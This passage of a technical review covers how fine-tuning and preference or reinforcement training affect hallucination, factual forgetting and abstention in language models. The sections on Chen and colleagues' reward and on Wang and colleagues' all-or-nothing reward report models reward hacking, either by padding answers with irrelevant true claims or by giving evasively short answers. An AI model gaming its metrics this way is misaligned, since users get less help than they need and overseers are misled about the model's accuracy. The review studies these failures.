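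They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B separately on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the familiar questions had the same even spread, but the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both resulting models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model drifted toward an even spread over the four letters and the second toward an even split between B and C.

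They then used trivia questions to compare three ways of labeling the data. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that reply more often instead. A third model trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random, and how often it abstained did not depend on how familiar the question was. So to learn when to abstain, the model has to see "I don't know" paired with the questions it can't answer.

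The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. Suppose a correct answer to a four-option question earns 2 points, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining also loses 3. A random guess is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, so guessing beats abstaining. If abstaining scores 0 instead, it beats guessing. Models trained with the first reward guessed, and models trained with the second abstained.

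Reward models also guess when they score unfamiliar statements. Kang and colleagues trained one on texts by GPT-3.5, which included true statements that were unfamiliar to Llama 2. It learned to give unfamiliar statements high scores, and then overrated false ones. They trained another on Llama 2's own texts, in which unfamiliar statements were mostly false, and it learned to give them low scores. After supervised fine-tuning alone, 47% of the claims in Llama 2's biographies were true, compared with 53% after fine-tuning with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For plot summaries, the share rose from 45% to 54% with the first and 80% with the second.

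The model trained with the cautious reward made about as many true claims as the others and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog and its owner. The cautious model wrote only that the show was a series of short films with puppets, which is much less detailed but much closer to the truth.

### Losing known facts to similar new ones

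In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) investigate why models lose known facts during fine-tuning. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, and they call this loss factual forgetting.

They used the same four categories but kept only the two extremes, which they divided into three groups:

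- 8,000 highly known facts, on which the model trains. These teach it the question-and-answer format.
- 8,000 unknown facts, on which the model also trains. Accuracy on these shows how well it learns new facts.
- A separate set of highly known facts, which the model never sees in training. Accuracy on these held-out facts shows how well it keeps old ones.

Kaplan and colleagues mainly used Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Within one or two passes over the training data, the model learned the format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. As it then began to learn the unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78%, and stopped falling once it had learned them. When they left the unknown facts out of the training data, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, with drops of 11–12 points.

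Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less well. On maybe-known facts, it fell from about 64% to 43% in the small model. Leaving out the unknown facts prevented most of this drop, but accuracy on weakly known facts then fell from about 16% to under 5%, whereas it stayed near 14% with the unknown facts included. Training only on facts that a model knows perfectly may make hard-to-recall facts even harder to recall.

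To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. They gave some places realistic names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and gave others random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly, in sets of a thousand to a million facts. Training on a million facts lowered its held-out accuracy by 39 points when the places had realistic names and by about 4 points when they had random identifiers.

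They also made hybrids by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

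| Kind of place name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic name, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic name, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The model forgot more about real places when its internal representations of the new names were more similar to those of real places. Replacing the countries with invented ones or random labels made almost no difference.

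### How learning about Bergadena can move Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain this pattern with a simplified model of memory. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents it inside the network, and each answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. A matrix $W$ stores all the facts by adding up $u_y k_x^\top$ for every subject and its answer. The score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is

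$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

and the network gives the answer with the highest score. Now the network takes one training step on a new fact, with subject $j$ and answer $a$. For an old subject $h$, the score of each answer $y$ changes by

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \times \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

- $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.
- $\bar{u}$ is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities that the network gave those answers for subject $j$ before the step.
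- $\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$ is the overlap between the keys of the new and old subjects.

The effect on an old subject's scores depends on that subject only through the overlap. Suppose the network learns that Bergadena is in Greece, after giving Greece a probability of 10% and Italy 30%. The learning rate is 0.5, and the answer directions are perpendicular, each of length 1. For any old place, this update raises the score of Greece by 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45 times the overlap and lowers the score of Italy by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 times the overlap.

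Suppose the network's initial scores for Milan are 1.00 for Italy and 0.70 for Greece. If Bergadena's overlap with Milan is 0.7, Greece rises to about 1.02 and Italy falls to about 0.90, so the network places Milan in Greece. If the new place is instead a random identifier with an overlap of only 0.1, Greece rises to about 0.75 and Italy falls to about 0.99, so the network still places Milan in Italy.

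These numbers exaggerate the effect of a single step, but small pushes add up over many new facts. With some further assumptions, Kaplan and colleagues derive

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right)$$

where $g$ is a decreasing function, $m_h$ is the lead of the correct answer over its closest rival, and $d$ is the length of the key vectors. $S_h$ is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with $h$. A fact with a narrow lead is easier to lose, which fits the heavy losses among maybe-known facts.

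The formula matches the order of the four rows in the table, but it does less well when the number of facts also changes. With the measured similarities used as overlaps, $S_h$ is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000, for a million random identifiers. For 10,000 realistic names it can't exceed 10,000, because no overlap is greater than 1. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, yet they led to a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the names. The measured similarity may be a poor proxy for the overlap that matters. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and it is probably best read as an explanation of why resemblance matters, not as a way to predict how much a model will forget.

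### Imitation, capacity and interference

Kaplan and colleagues weigh this explanation, interference, against two others. One is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts push out old ones. If so, a million random identifiers should do about as much damage as a million realistic names, but they did roughly a tenth as much. This is strong evidence that capacity was not the main cause, at least for a model of this size and up to a million facts.

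The other explanation, Schulman's, is imitation. It also seems to predict equal damage, because in both cases the model trains on answers it doesn't know. Kaplan and colleagues count the difference in damage against it, but the evidence is weaker here. A model can easily distinguish "Loc_fcfb46ee" from the name of a city, so it could learn to guess about identifiers without changing how it answers questions about cities.

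Their experiment counts errors only on questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, so it measures lost knowledge. Schulman was mainly concerned about questions that a model can't answer, and the experiments by Kang and colleagues show that fine-tuning controls how the model responds to them. The two explanations are compatible, since interference can explain why a model starts placing Milan in Greece, while imitation can explain why it invents a birthday for someone it knows nothing about.

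Interference between similar names doesn't easily explain all the lost knowledge either, because Gekhman and colleagues found that the damage spread to quite different kinds of question. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) offer one reason in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study, and taught a model about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about one attribute, such as field of study, for people it didn't know, and about the other attributes for people it knew. Its accuracy on that one attribute for people it knew fell by more than half, and it also got worse at questions about real-world facts.

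Including some people the model already knew about in the training data for the same attribute greatly reduced the harm. Even a few unknown facts did severe damage if the training data included no known facts of that type. Dang and colleagues traced the damage to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words in the text. After training on unknown facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name. Adding a penalty that kept attention close to its original pattern reduced errors, which suggests that the shift in attention was partly responsible.

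This looks a lot like a blind guess. If the model knows none of the answers to questions about fields of study, the name does little to help it predict the answer, and it can learn to ignore the name. Kaplan and colleagues may understate the role of guessing because they trained their models on known and unknown facts together, a condition in which Dang and colleagues found less damage.

Dang and colleagues also found that errors spread between questions with similar wording. Training on unknown facts in one task lowered accuracy by about 17 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and only about 7 points on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. Their remedy is to end training with known facts. When these made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy nearly matched that of a model trained only on known facts. The same data in random order worked less well.

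New facts can also leak directly into other answers. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) found that models taught unusual facts from 1,320 short texts then applied them in unrelated contexts. The probability that a model gave to a text's key words before learning the text predicted how much the text's facts would leak.

### Self-distillation and freezing layers

Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways to fine-tune a model with less forgetting. In self-distillation, the model first trains for one pass on known facts, which is enough to learn the format. The developer saves a frozen copy of the model at that point, called the teacher, and continues training on all the facts with the loss

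$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{distill}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token. $L_{\text{distill}}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ balances the two. Training can raise the probability of a new answer, but the loss increases if the model's other predictions shift away from the teacher's.

The other method, freezing, updates only some of the model's parameters. Language models alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers process each token separately and hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues trained one type of layer at a time and kept the other fixed.

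| Method | New facts learned | Held-out facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, known facts only | (none in the data) | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protects old facts because the model learns hardly any new ones. It still learns the format, and it answers correctly on 94.6% of the known facts it trains on. This suits a developer who wants to change a model's behavior but not its knowledge. The method may be less reliable in larger models. In an appendix on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Kaplan and colleagues report that training all the attention parameters did not prevent forgetting, so they had to train only one of the several matrices in each attention layer.

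With self-distillation, the model keeps most of the old facts and learns nearly all the new ones, though somewhat more slowly, and the developer has to run the teacher alongside it. Simpler methods that limit how far the parameters can move did much worse, with held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%. The benefit seems to come from preserving the teacher's probabilities for the likely tokens. Matching only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked about as well as matching all of them, while matching 76 random tokens did not reduce forgetting.

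These tests all used isolated facts. For a more realistic test, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, in which facts appear only in passing. They measured how often a judge model preferred Qwen's responses over reference answers, and how many of 229 held-out questions about known facts Qwen answered correctly.

| Model | Responses preferred | Held-out facts correct |
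|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Both methods kept more facts than ordinary fine-tuning, but training only the attention layers reduced the improvement in responses. Self-distillation's apparent advantage in how often its responses were preferred is within the test's margin of error of one or two points.

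The differences in factual accuracy are also modest. Ordinary fine-tuning ended 2.6 points below the original model, or about six questions out of 229. Its accuracy was 86.9% after three passes, higher than the final accuracy of either remedy, and fell to 80.3% after the fourth. Early stopping, which Gekhman and colleagues had recommended, might therefore have preserved as many facts as either remedy on this dataset. It is harder to apply when a model is learning many tasks, because each task may have a different best stopping point.

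Self-distillation and freezing keep fine-tuning from damaging what a model knows. They don't supply the facts that pretraining missed, and Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether either method changes how a model answers questions about those facts. Kang's results suggest that the model's answers to such questions depend on how the fine-tuning data answer unfamiliar questions, or on which responses earn the most reward when the model is unsure.

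## Rewarding accurate long answers

Training a model on better answers written for it risks teaching it to state facts it hasn't learned. A developer can avoid this by having the model generate the answers, then training it to favor the more accurate ones, using either preference pairs or a reward. Both methods require counting the true and false claims in thousands of long answers, which people are too slow to do. For FActScore, professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000.

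### Preference pairs from automatic fact-checking

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, replaced the people with programs. Their method, FactTune, has five steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, with some randomness so that they differ. Tian and colleagues used ten short biographies per person and six answers per medical question.
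2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into atomic claims.
3. A scorer gives each claim a number between 0 and 1, and the average over its claims is the answer's score.
4. Every two answers to the same prompt form a pair, and the one with the higher score becomes the chosen answer. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yield up to 13,320.
5. The model trains on all the sampled answers with supervised fine-tuning, and then on the pairs with DPO.

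One of the two scorers tested follows FActScore and has a small model check the claim against Wikipedia. The other uses no outside source. GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama 1 answers it 20 times. If the most common answer appears 14 times, the claim scores 0.7. A vaguer question, such as "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", could draw answers about basketball and lower the claim's score for no good reason.

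The second scorer relies on calibration, meaning that answers the model gives more consistently are more often right. But the score measures only that consistency, and a model can consistently give a false answer. As Tian and colleagues describe it, the score also doesn't depend on whether the most common answer matches the claim in the biography.

The DPO loss is the one given earlier, which one can also write as

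$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log \rho(y_c) - \log \rho(y_r)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\rho(y)$ is again the probability of an answer relative to the frozen starting model. The quantity $m$ is the lead that the chosen answer has gained over the rejected one. Training increases $m$, and two later methods work by changing how to calculate it.

The table shows the average number of claims per biography for 59 people who were not in the training set.

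| Model and training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, supervised fine-tuning | 13.8 | 12.2 | 56.8% |
| Llama 1, Wikipedia scorer | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81.2% |
| Llama 1, self-consistency scorer | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78.3% |
| Llama 2, supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Llama 2, Wikipedia scorer | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| Llama 2, self-consistency scorer | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |

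With the Wikipedia scorer, both models made far fewer false claims and somewhat more true ones, so shorter answers alone can't explain the improvement. With the self-consistency scorer, they made fewer true claims as well as fewer false ones, possibly because it gives low scores to facts that a model has learned but doesn't reproduce reliably.

The results on medical questions were weaker. Training with the Wikipedia scorer cut Llama 2's false claims from 6.8 to 3.5 per answer, but training with the self-consistency scorer slightly raised Llama 1's, from 6.3 to 6.9. When training started from Llama 2's chat version, which had already been through preference training, the Wikipedia scorer reduced false claims in biographies by 37%, from 6.4 to 4.1. The reduction was 61% for the version that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

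A model trained against an automatic checker might learn to exploit the checker's mistakes, so Tian and colleagues also hired people to check Llama 1's answers against Wikipedia. The reviewers rated 58% of the claims in its biographies as accurate before the Wikipedia-scored training and 85% after. FActScore gave higher figures, 67% and 92%, but a similar gain. For the medical answers, the human ratings rose from 66% to 84%. These ratings are good evidence that accuracy did improve, at least for the well-known people and common medical conditions in the test, all of which have Wikipedia pages.

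### A plainer style

Tian and colleagues also describe the tuned models' sentences as simpler and more direct, with fewer casual phrases and less of a conversational or storytelling style. GPT-4 judged the model trained with the Wikipedia scorer less conversational than the supervised model in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama 1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama 2. These samples are small, and the Llama 2 result is only five comparisons above an even split.

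Sample biographies of the businessman Mukesh Ambani illustrate the change. The supervised model covers his birth and parents, then his studies, then the growth of his company. The tuned model starts with his job titles and fortune, goes back to his birth, names his father, and ends with where he lives. Its version corrects his birthplace from Mumbai to Aden but reads like a list. The tuned model still makes mistakes. Its biography of Greta Gerwig says she was nominated for an acting Oscar for *Lady Bird*, a film she directed but did not act in.

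FactTune chooses answers by their share of true claims, which could favor plain answers even though the scoring doesn't refer to style. A sentence that links two events, or explains why someone took up a career, adds claims that can be false, and a sentence that only improves the flow doesn't raise the score. The comparison covers only factual answers, so it doesn't show how the same model writes stories.

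### Separating factual requests from other requests

FactTune trains on one kind of task at a time. A general chat model also has to write stories and give advice. Its ordinary preference training tends to favor long, detailed answers, which leave more room for false claims. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to add factuality training to such a model's training without applying it to every task.

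Lin and colleagues began with a smaller experiment on biographies. Llama 2 7B wrote more accurate biographies when it could retrieve documents, with a FActScore of 55.4 compared with 39.1 without them. They then trained the model with DPO, using the biographies written with retrieval as the chosen answers and the unaided ones as the rejected answers. This lowered the model's unaided score to 23.5 and raised its false claims from 22 to 35 per biography. When they instead built the pairs only from unaided biographies, ranked by FActScore, the score rose to 41.6.

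The retrieved biographies contain facts that the model doesn't know, which causes the same problem as in supervised fine-tuning. The score fell further here than it did with supervised fine-tuning on the same biographies, which lowered it only to 35.7.

FLAME then applies this lesson to general training in two stages, starting from the pretrained Llama 2 70B. A prompted model first sorts the instructions into those that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate its own answers to the factual instructions and human answers to the rest. Preference training uses pairs of answers to every instruction to reward following it well, and a second set of pairs, for the factual instructions only, to reward a higher share of true claims. Lin and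 colleagues drop a factual pair if its two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction.

FLAME raised FActScore on biographies by 5.6 points compared with the same two stages without these changes. A judge model preferred its answers on 51.2% of 805 general instructions, so helpfulness stayed about the same. Lin and colleagues found that this result depended mainly on sorting the instructions.

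In principle, this is a simple way to protect creative writing, because no factuality pair involves a story. But both kinds of task share the model's parameters, so the training could still change the stories, and that change might not show up in an average over 805 mixed instructions. The sorting can also go wrong. When Chen and colleagues tried something similar on real conversations between users and chatbots, a language model could not reliably pick out the fact-seeking questions, so they switched to synthetic ones.

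### Answers that mix true and false sentences

FactTune and FLAME rank whole answers, and a chosen answer often contains false sentences. Suppose it has four true sentences and one false one, and the rejected answer has two true sentences and three false ones. DPO then raises the probability of one false sentence and lowers that of two true ones. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, remove those three sentences from the calculation. A separate model labels every sentence as true or false, and the lead becomes

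$$m = \sum_{\text{true } s \,\in\, y_c} \log \rho(s) \;-\; \sum_{\text{false } s \,\in\, y_r} \log \rho(s)$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the relative probability of sentence $s$ after the text before it. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. The share of sentences that the labeling model rated true rose from 49.2% to 77.5%. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 68.4%, so the masks accounted for about nine points of the gain. However, the labeling model was also used to choose the training pairs. FActScore, which had no part in the training, rose by only about six points on the same questions, from 19.4% to 25.6%.

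Biographies were a harder test, since the training set contained none. Mask-DPO raised the small model's FActScore from 30.3% to 39.4%, close to the 40.5% of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The gain came mostly from the small model writing much less. False claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but true claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The larger model made 23.6 true claims per biography.

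Gu and colleagues also repeated FLAME's test of retrieved answers. They gave the model a reference document when it wrote the chosen answers and none when it wrote the rejected ones. Training on these pairs lowered the share of true sentences to 39.4%. The model wrote nearly twice as many true sentences as before and nearly three times as many false ones, which fits the idea that it had learned to make up details.

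They argue that the training changes a model's stored knowledge, not only which answers it tends to give. They let each model write up to 256 answers per question and kept the best one. If training merely made good answers more frequent, the untrained model should catch up as the number of attempts grows. It trailed by 23 points with one attempt and still trailed by 13 with 256. This is weak evidence of new knowledge because the score is the share of sentences that are true, so a model that has learned to leave out doubtful sentences would keep an advantage at any number of attempts.

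Spreading the same number of training questions over more topics raised the score. One question on each of 2,682 topics led to 69.0%, while three questions on each of 894 topics led to 65.0%. Training also helped more when the model's internal representations of the training topics were closer to those of the test topics.

### Preferences that favor false answers

General preference data can also point the wrong way. Asked for the capital of Australia, people may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney, the country's "largest and most iconic city", to the single word "Canberra". Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, correct such pairs with a method named F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual or not. If the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is factual, the two swap places. The loss then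 becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

where $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual and 0 if both answers have the same label. Subtracting $\lambda$ makes training push for longer on the pairs that differ in truth. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a pair in which the factual answer already has a lead of 20. The strength of the next update is proportional to $1 - \sigma(2)$, or 0.12, under ordinary DPO. With $\lambda = 100$, the value in the main experiments, it is $1 - \sigma(-8)$, or almost 1.

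The training set had 45,000 pairs, some of which contained deliberately false answers generated by a model. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factual reliability.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
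| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less reliable, which supports the complaint about preference data. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on every model, and it improved on the original model in every case except Gemma 2 2B, which it made worse. For Qwen2.5 14B, each part of F-DPO helped on its own. Swapping the labels alone lowered the rate to 3.6%, and adding the extra margin alone lowered it to 3.2%.

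GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and graded the results. Chaduvula and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between its grades and human grades on a sample. Their method also raised Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

The F-DPO paper warns that a very large $\lambda$ may suppress helpfulness, stylistic richness or creativity, and it recommends the method for factual and safety-critical tasks, not for open-ended or creative writing. F-DPO applies its labels to every pair in a general preference set, regardless of what the user asked for. FLAME would not need this warning if it sorted requests perfectly.

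### Reasoning models and facts

In all of these methods, the model learns from a fixed set of pairs. Online reinforcement learning instead scores new answers as the model generates them. It has been central to training reasoning models, but early results for factuality were poor. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models from early 2025 with similar models without reasoning training, on six sets of questions that call for long answers.

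| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |

QwQ had lower precision but gave more supported detail. DeepSeek-R1 was worse on both measures. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found the same pattern on three short-answer tests across six groups of models.

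These results don't necessarily contradict the evidence that reasoning helps a model recall facts, because those experiments switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas these compare models with different training. Chen and colleagues suspect that the training is responsible, which had concentrated on mathematics and code. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning, which a reward for the final answer alone doesn't penalize.

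Li and Ng's remedy is to check each sentence of the reasoning against evidence. Training then makes supported sentences more likely and contradicted ones less likely, whether or not the final answer is right. They report fewer hallucinations and better performance in mathematics. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, had less success when they checked every claim in the reasoning behind long answers. Their models became more faithful to supplied documents but less accurate on open questions. The researchers suggest that the checker may have counted tentative steps as false claims, even though the model later corrected them.

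### A reward with three terms

Chen and colleagues built a reward for the long answer itself. The first obstacle was speed, because VeriScore took about two minutes to check one answer. By running its steps in parallel they brought this under five seconds. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO, using the reward

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

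- $F/(T+1)$ is approximately the factual precision. $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total number of claims, and the 1 prevents division by zero.
- $\log(1+F)$ rewards detail. The logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before.
- $W$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one that the original model wrote, and 0 otherwise. It is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful.

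An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The reward includes the second and third terms because the first is easy to exploit. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law. It then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for both precision and detail but contained almost no information about Wildes.

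This kind of padding is a form of reward hacking, and the formula shows why it raises the reward. If an answer makes 20 claims, of which 10 are supported, the formula's first term is 10/21, or 0.48. Adding 20 true but irrelevant claims raises the term to 30/41, or 0.73, although all ten unsupported claims are still there. Removing those ten claims instead would raise it further, to 10/11, or 0.91, but the model would have to know which ones they are, which it doesn't need to know to pad the answer.

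The detail term slightly increases the reward for padding, in this example by another 0.01 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and by 0.10 with $\lambda = 0.1$. The third term is supposed to discourage padding, but with $\mu = 0.1$ an answer can lose at most 0.1 for being less helpful, while padding gains 0.26 from the first term alone.

Chen and colleagues trained the model with different combinations of terms. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

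| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

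The second and third rows have the best results on precision and detail alone. Adding the detail term raised both measures but lowered the win rate judged by GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points. Padding returned when detail was given a large weight.

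The model that Chen and colleagues present as their main result has $\lambda = 0$, so it doesn't use the detail term, but its supported claims still rose by 23%. The first term may itself encourage some length, because of the 1 in its denominator. One true claim on its own scores 0.50, five score 0.83 and fifty score 0.98.

A model trained with DPO, on pairs of similar length that differed in precision, reached 67.8%, almost the same as the main model, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Part of the difference in win rate comes from the relevance term, which the DPO pairs lacked. Online training on precision alone is a fairer comparison. It had a win rate of 43.5% and produced more supported claims than DPO (30.0 compared with 25.7). On these figures, online training was better than DPO, and the choice of reward mattered at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

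The results on the hardest set of questions suggest that the main model's answers still contained some padding. Precision there rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, and supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, but the win rate was only 47.1%. A model that recalled more than twice as many useful facts should have won more often. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers, which would have cost about $4 per answer, and they used versions of VeriScore for both the reward and the final test.

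Amatya and colleagues, who retested published methods, report that the relevance term in this reward contributes little and that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims. This padding isn't peculiar to this reward, since it occurred in about two-fifths of the long answers from every method that gives them. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes the same hack for a penalty on the share of false claims, where a model can dilute its errors with correct statements of little value. Its remedy is to weight claims so that redundant ones count for less.

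### Evasive brevity

A model can also raise its precision by making fewer claims. Wang and colleagues trained two small reasoning models, MiMo 7B and Qwen3 4B, with an all-or-nothing reward for long answers. An answer earns 1 if a checker finds support for every claim in it and 0 otherwise. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward of this kind as sparse but robust, because padding an answer with true claims cannot make up for an error.

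The all-or-nothing reward encourages brevity. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. An answer with 20 claims then earns the reward 12% of the time, and one with five claims earns it 59% of the time. Wang and colleagues subtracted up to 0.2 from the reward of answers with little information, but in this example cutting 15 claims raises the average reward by 0.47 before that penalty.

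Both models did give shorter answers. The following figures show the number of accurate claims per answer, calculated by multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were accurate. They are for a version of the training that also checked a summary of the model's reasoning.

| Model and test | True claims before | True claims after | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
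| MiMo 7B, general topics | 19.7 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, general topics | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| MiMo 7B, biographies | 3.8 | 3.1 | 15.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, biographies | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |

On biographies, where the models had mostly been wrong, the training removed many false claims and few or no true ones. This was partly because the models declined to answer some questions, which another part of the training rewarded. Qwen3 learned to decline about 30% of the biography questions and MiMo about 20%. On general topics, where at least 85% of the claims had been true before training, Qwen3 lost three true claims for every false one. The share of its claims that were accurate rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, but this measure does not count the true claims it stopped making.

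Wang and colleagues describe very short or uninformative answers as an evasive strategy and a common failure in their experiments. They tried two other ways to prevent it. The first gave a reward when a judge model rated the new answer more informative than the original model's. This didn't increase the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge kept rating the short ones higher. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. This made answers longer, but they were the least accurate of all the versions on all three tests of long answers.

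### Why longer answers are less precise

Shorter answers are more precise even without any training. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people at five requested lengths. The share of supported claims fell steadily with length, from 94.5% at about 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

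There are at least three possible reasons. An early error might lead to later ones, the growing text might make the model less accurate, or the model might run out of facts it knows well. Separate experiments tested each reason.

To test whether errors spread, the researchers changed the facts in the first sentence of each biography, for example by giving the wrong date of birth, and had GPT-4o write the rest. The rest was about as accurate as before (91.2% of claims supported, compared with 90.8%). An unsupported claim made another slightly more likely immediately afterwards, but the effect soon disappeared.

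In one test of the effect of a longer text, the model wrote a section on a person's early life, followed by 200 words on their career. Extending the early-life section from 100 to about 400 words changed the precision of the career section by only a quarter of a point.

The third explanation had the most support. The researchers compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split between two topics, giving each topic the same total coverage in both conditions. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic at a time and 88.3% with two. Other pairs of topics gave similar differences. GPT-4o seems to state its most reliable facts first and less reliable ones later.

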